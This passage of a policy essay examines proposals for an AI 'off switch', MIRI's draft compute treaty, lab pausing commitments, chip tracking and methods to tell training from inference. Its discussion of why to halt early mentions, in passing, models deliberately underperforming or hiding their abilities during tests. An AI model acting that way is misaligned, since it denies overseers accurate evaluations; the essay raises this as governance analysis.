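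The switch could have several settings. The response to terrorists misusing a model might be much narrower than the response to a model acting on its own, and a first version might work only in the United States. In 2025 Barnett and Scher conceded that plans for an off switch still lacked a concrete goal, and asked whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it.

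The US government has since answered a small part of that question by showing that it can quickly take a particular model off the market. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Stopping the training of the next model is harder, because training happens out of public view and an official has to know about it first.

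Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told Canada's parliament that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. He described the switch as the ability to impose "fairly strenuous restrictions" on developing, deploying and spreading the most powerful general systems on the path to superintelligence, if the political will existed. He said that the world does not have that ability yet, and that MIRI's draft treaty was a first attempt to list its parts.

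### Four courses and four dangers

Barnett and Scher compare their proposal with three other courses that they think governments might take.

In a US national project, the government would take control of frontier development, guard the results closely and race to build superintelligence before China. It would then use the system to gain a decisive advantage over every other state. Barnett and Scher base this course on writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by Amodei. The government would need to measure the American lead accurately, which is hard if models deliberately underperform in tests.

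Under light-touch regulation, companies would keep making the main decisions. Barnett and Scher expect foreign spies to steal the best models, because no company can yet keep out a determined state. They also expect developers to release powerful models openly. Some people hope to counter the resulting threats by developing defensive technology faster, but Barnett and Scher doubt this would work against biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against.

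The last course is a threat of sabotage, similar to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looked dangerous, first by launching cyberattacks or corrupting its models, and in extreme cases by destroying data centres or chip factories. If the threats were credible, nobody would start such a project.

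Sabotage is attractive because it requires little trust. Each state acts out of self-interest, and a state that would never sign a treaty might still be deterred. But sabotage works only if a state can discover and disable a rival's project before it produces a decisive advantage. That may be possible while frontier training requires many thousands of chips in large, visible buildings, but it could stop being possible if algorithms improve or AI systems begin to speed up their own development. Security would also have to keep terrorists out while remaining weak enough for rival states to see in, which seems difficult to maintain for decades. And a state that has given up on military dominance might still build a dangerous system for economic reasons.

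Barnett and Scher rate each course against four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or an authoritarian regime become permanent.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

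These are the judgements of two people who already favour a halt, and they aren't based on numerical estimates. The halt does at least as well as every alternative in every column, so it would still come first if a reader crossed out loss of control. Even so, I think the ranking depends on alignment failing.

The columns omit the drawbacks of a halt, which Barnett and Scher list separately: it is hard to carry out, it delays the benefits of AI, and it is not a complete strategy. Someone who expects alignment to fail will accept almost any such drawback, but someone who expects it to succeed gains much less safety from a halt with the same drawbacks and may reasonably reject it.

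A reader's beliefs about alignment also affect how they rate the national project. MIRI argues that an American victory wouldn't last, because the AI systems would end up with the power. If American engineers could align their system, the victory might last, and the government could use the system to suppress misuse and rival projects. But lock-in would then be a greater danger, because one government would have unmatched power.

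The halt's low ratings also assume that it works. Barnett and Scher rate a halt that states have agreed to and kept, and they include no row for one that fails. If careful developers stopped and reckless ones carried on in secret, the risk of losing control might not be low. The low rating for war is also doubtful if governments have to use force to maintain the halt.

The table's most serious omission is strictly regulated development, in which governments license frontier developers, inspect them and make them slow down when safety work falls behind. Many critics of a halt who worry about AI, including MacAskill, want something closer to this than to any course in the table. The table also combines the off switch with the halt, although the argument for the switch depends on separating them. A government could build the switch, regulate developers strictly and never order a halt. Barnett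 and Scher acknowledge that their courses will probably be mixed in practice, and discuss some sequences, such as an American pause followed by an international one. But their table can't show that a halt is better than regulated development with a working off switch in reserve.

### Whether to wait for a warning

Even people who want the switch disagree about when to use it. MIRI wants governments to halt development before a dangerous model exists, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one. Testing can reveal what a finished model does, but by then the developer may already be using it internally, as OpenAI was during the Hugging Face attack. Tests can also miss a danger if a model hides its abilities or improves faster than researchers can write new tests. The first serious failure might also be too severe to survive.

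The longer a government takes to act on a test result, the lower it has to set the threshold for acting. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if officials need a year to act, models will by then be handling tasks eight times as long. If danger rises with task length, officials would have to set the threshold at one-eighth of the dangerous length. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have to set it at a little under a third. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but any threshold has to allow for this delay.

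The best argument for waiting is that an early halt could be both mistaken and short-lived. Researchers learn more about which dangers are real from each generation of models, and a government that stops too soon has to guess what to prohibit. Voters may not tolerate losing years of benefits to avoid a danger they have never seen. If nothing bad happened, officials would also find it harder to use the switch again. Barnett and Scher recognise that false alarms could be harmful and leave the right balance as an open question.

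In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that before the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed forcing every company to slow down, because the tools for doing so were poor and it was too early. But he wanted governments to prepare, and to make any company that failed its safety tests pause until it could pass them. After the attack, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models.

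In September, lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote that the summer's incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). No government responded by halting frontier development. Barnett and Scher had already argued that people read the same evidence differently and that an emergency may lead only to "shallow, local patches". A warning with many victims might have more effect, but waiting for a bigger warning means accepting a bigger risk that it won't be survivable.

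Basing a pause on test results might avoid both acting on guesswork and waiting for a disaster. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause if the capabilities are dangerous enough. The idea is popular partly because it does not define "dangerous enough".

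OpenAI has such a threshold. In its Preparedness Framework, the company pledged to pause development at the top risk level, "critical", until it has better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the July attack might have crossed this threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm this. In August the company slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework.

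Anthropic had already abandoned a stricter promise in February 2026, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

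OpenAI's delay shows that a threshold can change what a company does. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and remained free to change it. In September OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Such standards would need outside testers, someone with the authority to decide, and a way to stop a developer that refused. These are also parts of an off switch, so people who favour thresholds have good reason to support building one, even if they would use it much later than MIRI would.

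### From "off switch" to "pacing"

In June 2026 a version of the idea came from Anthropic, one of the companies that the switch would stop. Marina Favaro and Clark published *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects. They reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

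Favaro and Clark also presented evidence about AI's ability to do research. In one test, Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. It made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude's ability to choose what to investigate was harder to measure. The researchers took 129 moments when a human colleague had chosen a poor next step, and a separate Claude judged the model's suggestion better in 64 per cent of them. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the model's suggestion was judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. Favaro and Clark concluded that AI can't yet build its own successor unaided, but that it might do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

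Favaro and Clark argued that humanity would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. They wrote that if developers could verify one another's behaviour, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause when the other leading developers did. On CNN, Clark compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. He and Favaro acknowledged that the brake would be hard to build, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and earlier arms-control systems took decades to develop.

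Four days later, OpenAI published its own essay, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which supported an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. Altman and Pachocki also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and argued that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. If so, halting too early would take away a tool that researchers need, though MIRI would answer that nobody can safely rely on alignment research done by systems that aren't yet aligned.

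The broadest endorsement came on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

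The number of signatories rose from 1,224 soon after publication to 1,324 by 2 August, the figure in Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and later to 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz quoted an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn:

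| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The shares of staff who signed are small, and half the signatures counted came from one company. But the statement was only a day old, the staff numbers include people who don't work on AI research, and senior scientists signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues. The signatures are good evidence of concern among the people who lead the work, but weak evidence of what most employees think.

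The idea had become much milder by this point. MIRI's switch could stop dangerous development everywhere for decades. Favaro and Clark wanted an option to slow down or pause temporarily, and the July signatories wanted tools for pacing automated AI research. Their statement does not mention extinction or a halt, which Mowshowitz thought was why so many people could sign it. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he was not in favour of stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

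Soares welcomed the statement as progress but thought it badly understated the danger. He objected to the suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence, and would have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away. He is probably right, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for the switch that MIRI wants.

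### When readiness replaces stopping

Campaigners for a ban worry that companies will talk about having the option to pause instead of pausing. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI accused Anthropic and OpenAI of reassuring people who fear AI while promising investors rapid progress. When CNN asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, he answered that the company had built powerful technology and "we're going to keep building it". ControlAI predicted that the companies would speak out less against a pause but otherwise change little.

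Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted, proposed a test of sincerity. The company with the best model could let everyone else use it but stop using it for its own frontier research. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself; his point was that Anthropic had chosen to do the opposite. His proposal wouldn't necessarily slow frontier progress, since a competitor could use the model to overtake its maker, but a company could make this sacrifice without waiting for a treaty.

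A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* replied that Favaro and Clark had made a definite commitment to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results. That does not commit them to stopping. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's release in August is a better answer to ControlAI, because it went further than ControlAI had predicted. However, OpenAI gave no outside authority the power to make it slow a release again.

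The objection also assumes that companies or governments would otherwise have stopped, and there is little sign of that. The objection has more force in politics, where a legislator can endorse preparation and consider the matter settled. Favaro and Clark themselves wrote that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The July statement specifies none of these, so a government could grant its request in full, pay for years of research and still have no power to stop a training run.

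## Setting compute limits and checking that they are kept

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies make these chips, and large clusters of them draw so much power that they are hard to hide. MIRI's draft treaty relies on both facts. It would cap the computation used to train any model and put nearly every chip that could be used to break the cap under inspection. Scher and colleagues call many of the treaty's numbers best guesses that need further study, but they are specific enough to check.

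### Who would run the system

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could act only by unanimous agreement. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose rule changes. The body's director-general could change a compute limit immediately if waiting looked dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

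The vetoes protect each power from the other, but they also weaken the inspections. A country that suspects a secret data centre may request a "challenge inspection", and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's order. But the council can order one only by consensus, so as the text stands the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. The clause is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the host no right to refuse, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever requested such an inspection under the convention. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and forbidding them to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

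### Two limits on training

Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, then wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission. The technical body could exempt applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

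These limits are far below the amount of compute developers now use. Scher and colleagues estimate that two openly released models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or four and five times the proposed maximum. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the largest training run known by mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the maximum. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is only an extrapolation. Developers often publish too little for a direct estimate, in which case Epoch AI uses indirect evidence such as test scores.

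MIRI's limit is also the strictest of the four that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares, all from proposals to ban training above a stated size. One of the others sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and two set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it didn't forbid them.

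Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods keep raising what a given amount of training can achieve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the requirement would shrink by a factor of 729 in six years, and a run at the legal maximum would match Grok 4 before then. The draft therefore restricts research as well as compute.

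### Whether FLOP measures danger

FLOP is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed users in early 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Each earlier GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue that pattern, but OpenAI broke with it and improved the model in other ways.

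Scher and colleagues agree that it would be better to limit capabilities directly. They chose to limit computation because a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This reasoning seems right but incomplete. A ceiling can work even if it doesn't rank models correctly, as long as it is low enough that nothing dangerous can be trained beneath it. With current methods, a ceiling 500 times below the largest known run is probably low enough.

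The objection is stronger for methods that nobody has invented yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress in one step. They admit that a similar advance could come with little warning, and that some other approach to AI might need far less compute. The technical body would test models trained between the two limits to see whether a given amount of computation produces more capability than before. These tests would catch gradual progress but might not reveal a sudden, secret advance until too late.

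A low limit also creates a lot of paperwork. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, and it warns that the number of published models above a limit as low as 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times what it projects. MIRI's approval process would start at 10²² FLOP, and inspectors from two foreign governments would have to agree on each run.

### What sixteen chips can do

The training limits would have little effect if anyone could hide a large group of chips. The draft therefore requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few private individuals.

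An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format long common in AI training. Suppose that 16 of them run at half their peak speed, which is realistic but optimistic:

- Speed: 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- Time to 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.
- Time to 10²⁴ FLOP: a hundred times as long, or about four years.

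The owner of an unmonitored group of chips could fairly easily reach the level of compute that requires approval, but would need a very long time to reach the banned level.

The draft gives shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, though less accurately. The treaty would count every 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a law-abiding developer couldn't get around the limit by switching formats. A hidden cluster that switched, however, would reach the limit in half the time. Chips that perform 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones would cut the two years to one, if developers could train good models with 4-bit arithmetic. The extra speed would not make these chips count as more H100s under the treaty, because one of its measures multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits.

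Larger hidden clusters are much more worrying. At 8-bit precision, 1,000 H100s would exceed the banned level in 12 days and perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Ten thousand would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ in a year, more than half the number used to train Grok 4.

A cheat might instead spread the work over many small sites. If this caused no loss of efficiency, 100 sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 1,000 such sites a year and require about $500 million in chips at 2025 prices. In practice, both would take longer because the sites would have to constantly exchange updates over ordinary internet connections, which are slow.

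Scher and colleagues anticipated this. They count chips as a single cluster if they work together on one task, however far apart they are, or if their machines share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second in total. They also limit each unmonitored site to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site of that size could train a model of up to about 80 billion weights. A larger model would have to be split between sites, which would make slow connections a bigger handicap. The draft would also ban research into decentralised training.

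These measures make scattered training illegal and awkward, but they don't make it easier to detect. Scher and colleagues say that the limit may have to fall to 8 H100s, and that lower limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten add that training over slow connections is improving and will make any limit harder to maintain.

### Models that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The weights of many of these models are public, so the draft lets people keep using them but bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

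This is one of the weaker limits. Sixteen H100s, which are legal to own without monitoring, would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days using 8-bit arithmetic. Someone could therefore use them to break the rule, starting from a model that may already be very capable. Scher and colleagues say that preventing large modifications is feasible, but they don't claim that it would be easy.

### Finding the chips already in use

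The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the total capacity of the world's AI chips had passed that of 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

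Monitoring would have to extend beyond the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google's and Meta's AI labs used about another 15 per cent. The rest, roughly half or more, was elsewhere, such as in cloud services for other businesses or in systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

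Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, give the best public figures for how many chips outsiders can find. Epoch AI has matched 15 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular facility, and has traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China in general. Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million, which is 5 per cent of the total and enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

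The 15 per cent figure is much lower than a government could achieve. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and used only public sources, such as building permits and satellite images. Under the treaty, owners would have to report their chips, and officials could check the reports against manufacturers' sales records, interview data centre technicians and search suspicious buildings. Whistleblowers and their families would get protection and asylum. Governments could also pay owners to hand over small groups of chips or move them to a monitored site, where the owners could keep using them remotely.

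The difficulty depends mostly on size. The table combines the timetable in an appendix to the draft with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what a facility looks like from outside. The training times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned deadline to register | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large building with its own power infrastructure |
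| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Almost nothing |

Most chips are in a small number of large facilities, so inspectors could secure most of the world's computing power in the first days. The last clusters would take far longer. The treaty's main text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but under the timetable in the appendix, states would miss that deadline because the smallest clusters would take until the second year.

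Detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier of satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below, though four is a very small sample. Electricity records don't solve the problem, because a cluster of 100 H100s uses about 100 kilowatts and millions of commercial buildings each use about as much. Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better than any published method, but that if a state deliberately hid a facility, nobody could fully rule out one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

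Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Scher later called secret data centres the most difficult challenge. A government that signed the treaty could be confident that a rival wasn't training with most of its known chips, but not that the rival had no hidden cluster capable of exceeding the compute limit.

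### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. A factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. Exports to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused.

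Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be technically sufficient today, because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own supply chain, which would make the job harder but still feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider legal, commercial or sovereignty disputes. The draft addresses some of these with rules to protect trade secrets and a procedure for settling disputes between states.

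Inspectors might eventually check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as novel but not invasive, and inspectors' visits as established but invasive. The method needs a chip that can securely prove its identity, and it can't locate a chip that doesn't reply.

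### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what the chips are being used for. The treaty would allow companies to run existing models but not to train large new ones, so the main task is to tell training from inference.

Training and inference use chips differently. During inference, data passes through the model in one direction to produce an answer. Training adds a second pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations as the first. The chip then updates the weights. Memory speed is the main limit on this step, so the chip briefly draws less power. The cycle repeats thousands of times, producing a recognisable pattern in the electricity supply.

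In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and correctly separated training from other work 98.2 per cent of the time. Companies would be more willing to share these readings because they reveal nothing about the model's weights or the training data.

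Even at that accuracy, the system could raise many false alarms in a large data centre. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the runs that weren't training, so 10,000 chips running only inference might set off about 300 false alarms in each round of checks. Repeated checks would help if the errors were random. Accuracy also fell when the researchers disguised training as something else, to below half in the hardest case. The method works only if the owner can't falsify the readings. On today's chips the owner's software reports them, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware, which Rahman (who works at MIRI) and Tajdari assume but did not build.

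An inspector could instead measure the power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and classified its work from five-second recordings. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models absent from the classifier's training data. Disguising the work made detection harder here too, but it also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A disguised run would therefore take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, giving inspectors more time to catch it.

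Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip and models of 4 to 21 billion weights, so their result may not hold for thousands of connected chips training a far larger model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in the power draw of a whole data centre, but tests the idea on simulated data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking what an operator has declared.

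Inspectors could also check declarations by repeating some of the work. The operator would record what each chip was supposed to have done, and inspectors would rerun random samples on chips they trusted. If 5 per cent of the records were false, 60 random samples would include at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence for such checks from a cluster's network traffic, but it does not cover undeclared chips, so an operator could declare everything honestly at one site and still cheat by using undeclared chips at another.

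Much simpler tools already exist. Inspectors can live on site, cameras can monitor the machines, and engineers can replace fast network cables with slow ones that are good enough for most inference but not for large-scale training. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Secure controls inside the chips will take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for good ones, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was published at least a year earlier. Until such controls exist, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access, and chips that inspectors can't adequately check would have to be switched off.

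The rule on switching off chips is the draft's best answer to doubts about the technology, since a chip without power can't train anything. But it is expensive, and countries might not apply it to military and intelligence data centres, where it matters most. The treaty would allow inspectors less physical access to these sites, because no government would let a rival's inspectors roam through them. Scher and colleagues suggest relying more on automated checks there, but those tools need the most development, so a state that wanted to cheat would have an obvious reason to do it at these sites.

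Destroying the world's AI chips would avoid most of these problems. A country that broke the treaty would first have to rebuild its chip industry, which could take a decade or more and would be easy to notice. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because they think monitoring can work and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### When running a model becomes the danger

The treaty's separation of training from inference is becoming less useful. A limit on training doesn't restrict inference-time scaling. Developers also rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favor what worked. The attempts are inference, so much of the process looks like ordinary use. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so the limit legally covers it, but that doesn't solve the problem of detecting it.

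*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive plan for governing inference. Many AI companies already screen what their models are used for. But a company can search its own traffic for dangerous requests much more easily than it can prove to a foreign inspector that it has searched everything.

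Scher and colleagues conceded most of this. They wrote that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research. They thought their plan was adequate because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to advance that research substantially. They added that once a model could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would also have to control inference, by more invasive means.

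That assumption is now doubtful, since Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026. A government that adopted the draft today would probably need some control over inference from the start. The training limits would still be useful because they would prevent larger models, but the version of the treaty that Scher and colleagues considered technically sufficient in 2025 may no longer be enough. They had warned that this might happen if governments delayed.

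### Introducing the limits in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. An appendix describes one hypothetical route, which they say is not a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification. In the second, they would set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential lists of data centres each year and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test the inspection methods on each other's chips. The treaty would take effect in the fourth stage.

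With this order, countries would find out whether the inspections worked before their security depended on them, and the early steps would be useful even if the talks later failed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that governments could start testing some of the same tools now, while enforcing export controls on chips.

But a slow start would also make the final limits harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 during three years of preparation. Negotiators would then need a limit of about 4 × 10²² FLOP to prevent the same capabilities as a 10²⁴ FLOP limit does today, and 16 H100s could reach the lower limit in about four weeks.

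## Restricting AI research and stopping violators

Better methods would make AI more capable even if inspectors enforced every chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no way to sustain a long halt without it.

### How better methods undo a limit on chips

The draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. The treaty would monitor training runs starting at 10²² FLOP and ban them starting at 10²⁴. At the estimated rate, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). Anyone could then train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today without telling an inspector, and match one that takes 10²⁶ today, a frontier-sized run in 2025, without breaking the ban.

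Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, and one more advance of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that someone could find much better algorithms.

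Yudkowsky proposed in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* to keep lowering the ceiling, but that works only for a while. To give the same assurance, the largest group of chips that owners may keep unmonitored would also have to shrink threefold a year, from 16 H100s to less than one in three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt any ban. It argues that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so steering development may be more feasible than restricting it. MIRI accepts the premise but concludes that the research has to stop.

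### Whether threefold a year is right

Some newer measurements support the threefold figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how fast the price of running open models was falling, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.2-fold for the same kind of data. Estimates that cover all of training are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study behind the threefold figure, now guesses tenfold. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), one of its researchers found 16-fold to 60-fold and expected about twentyfold for the following year.

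| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed (range) | Years for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² (range) |
|---|---|---|
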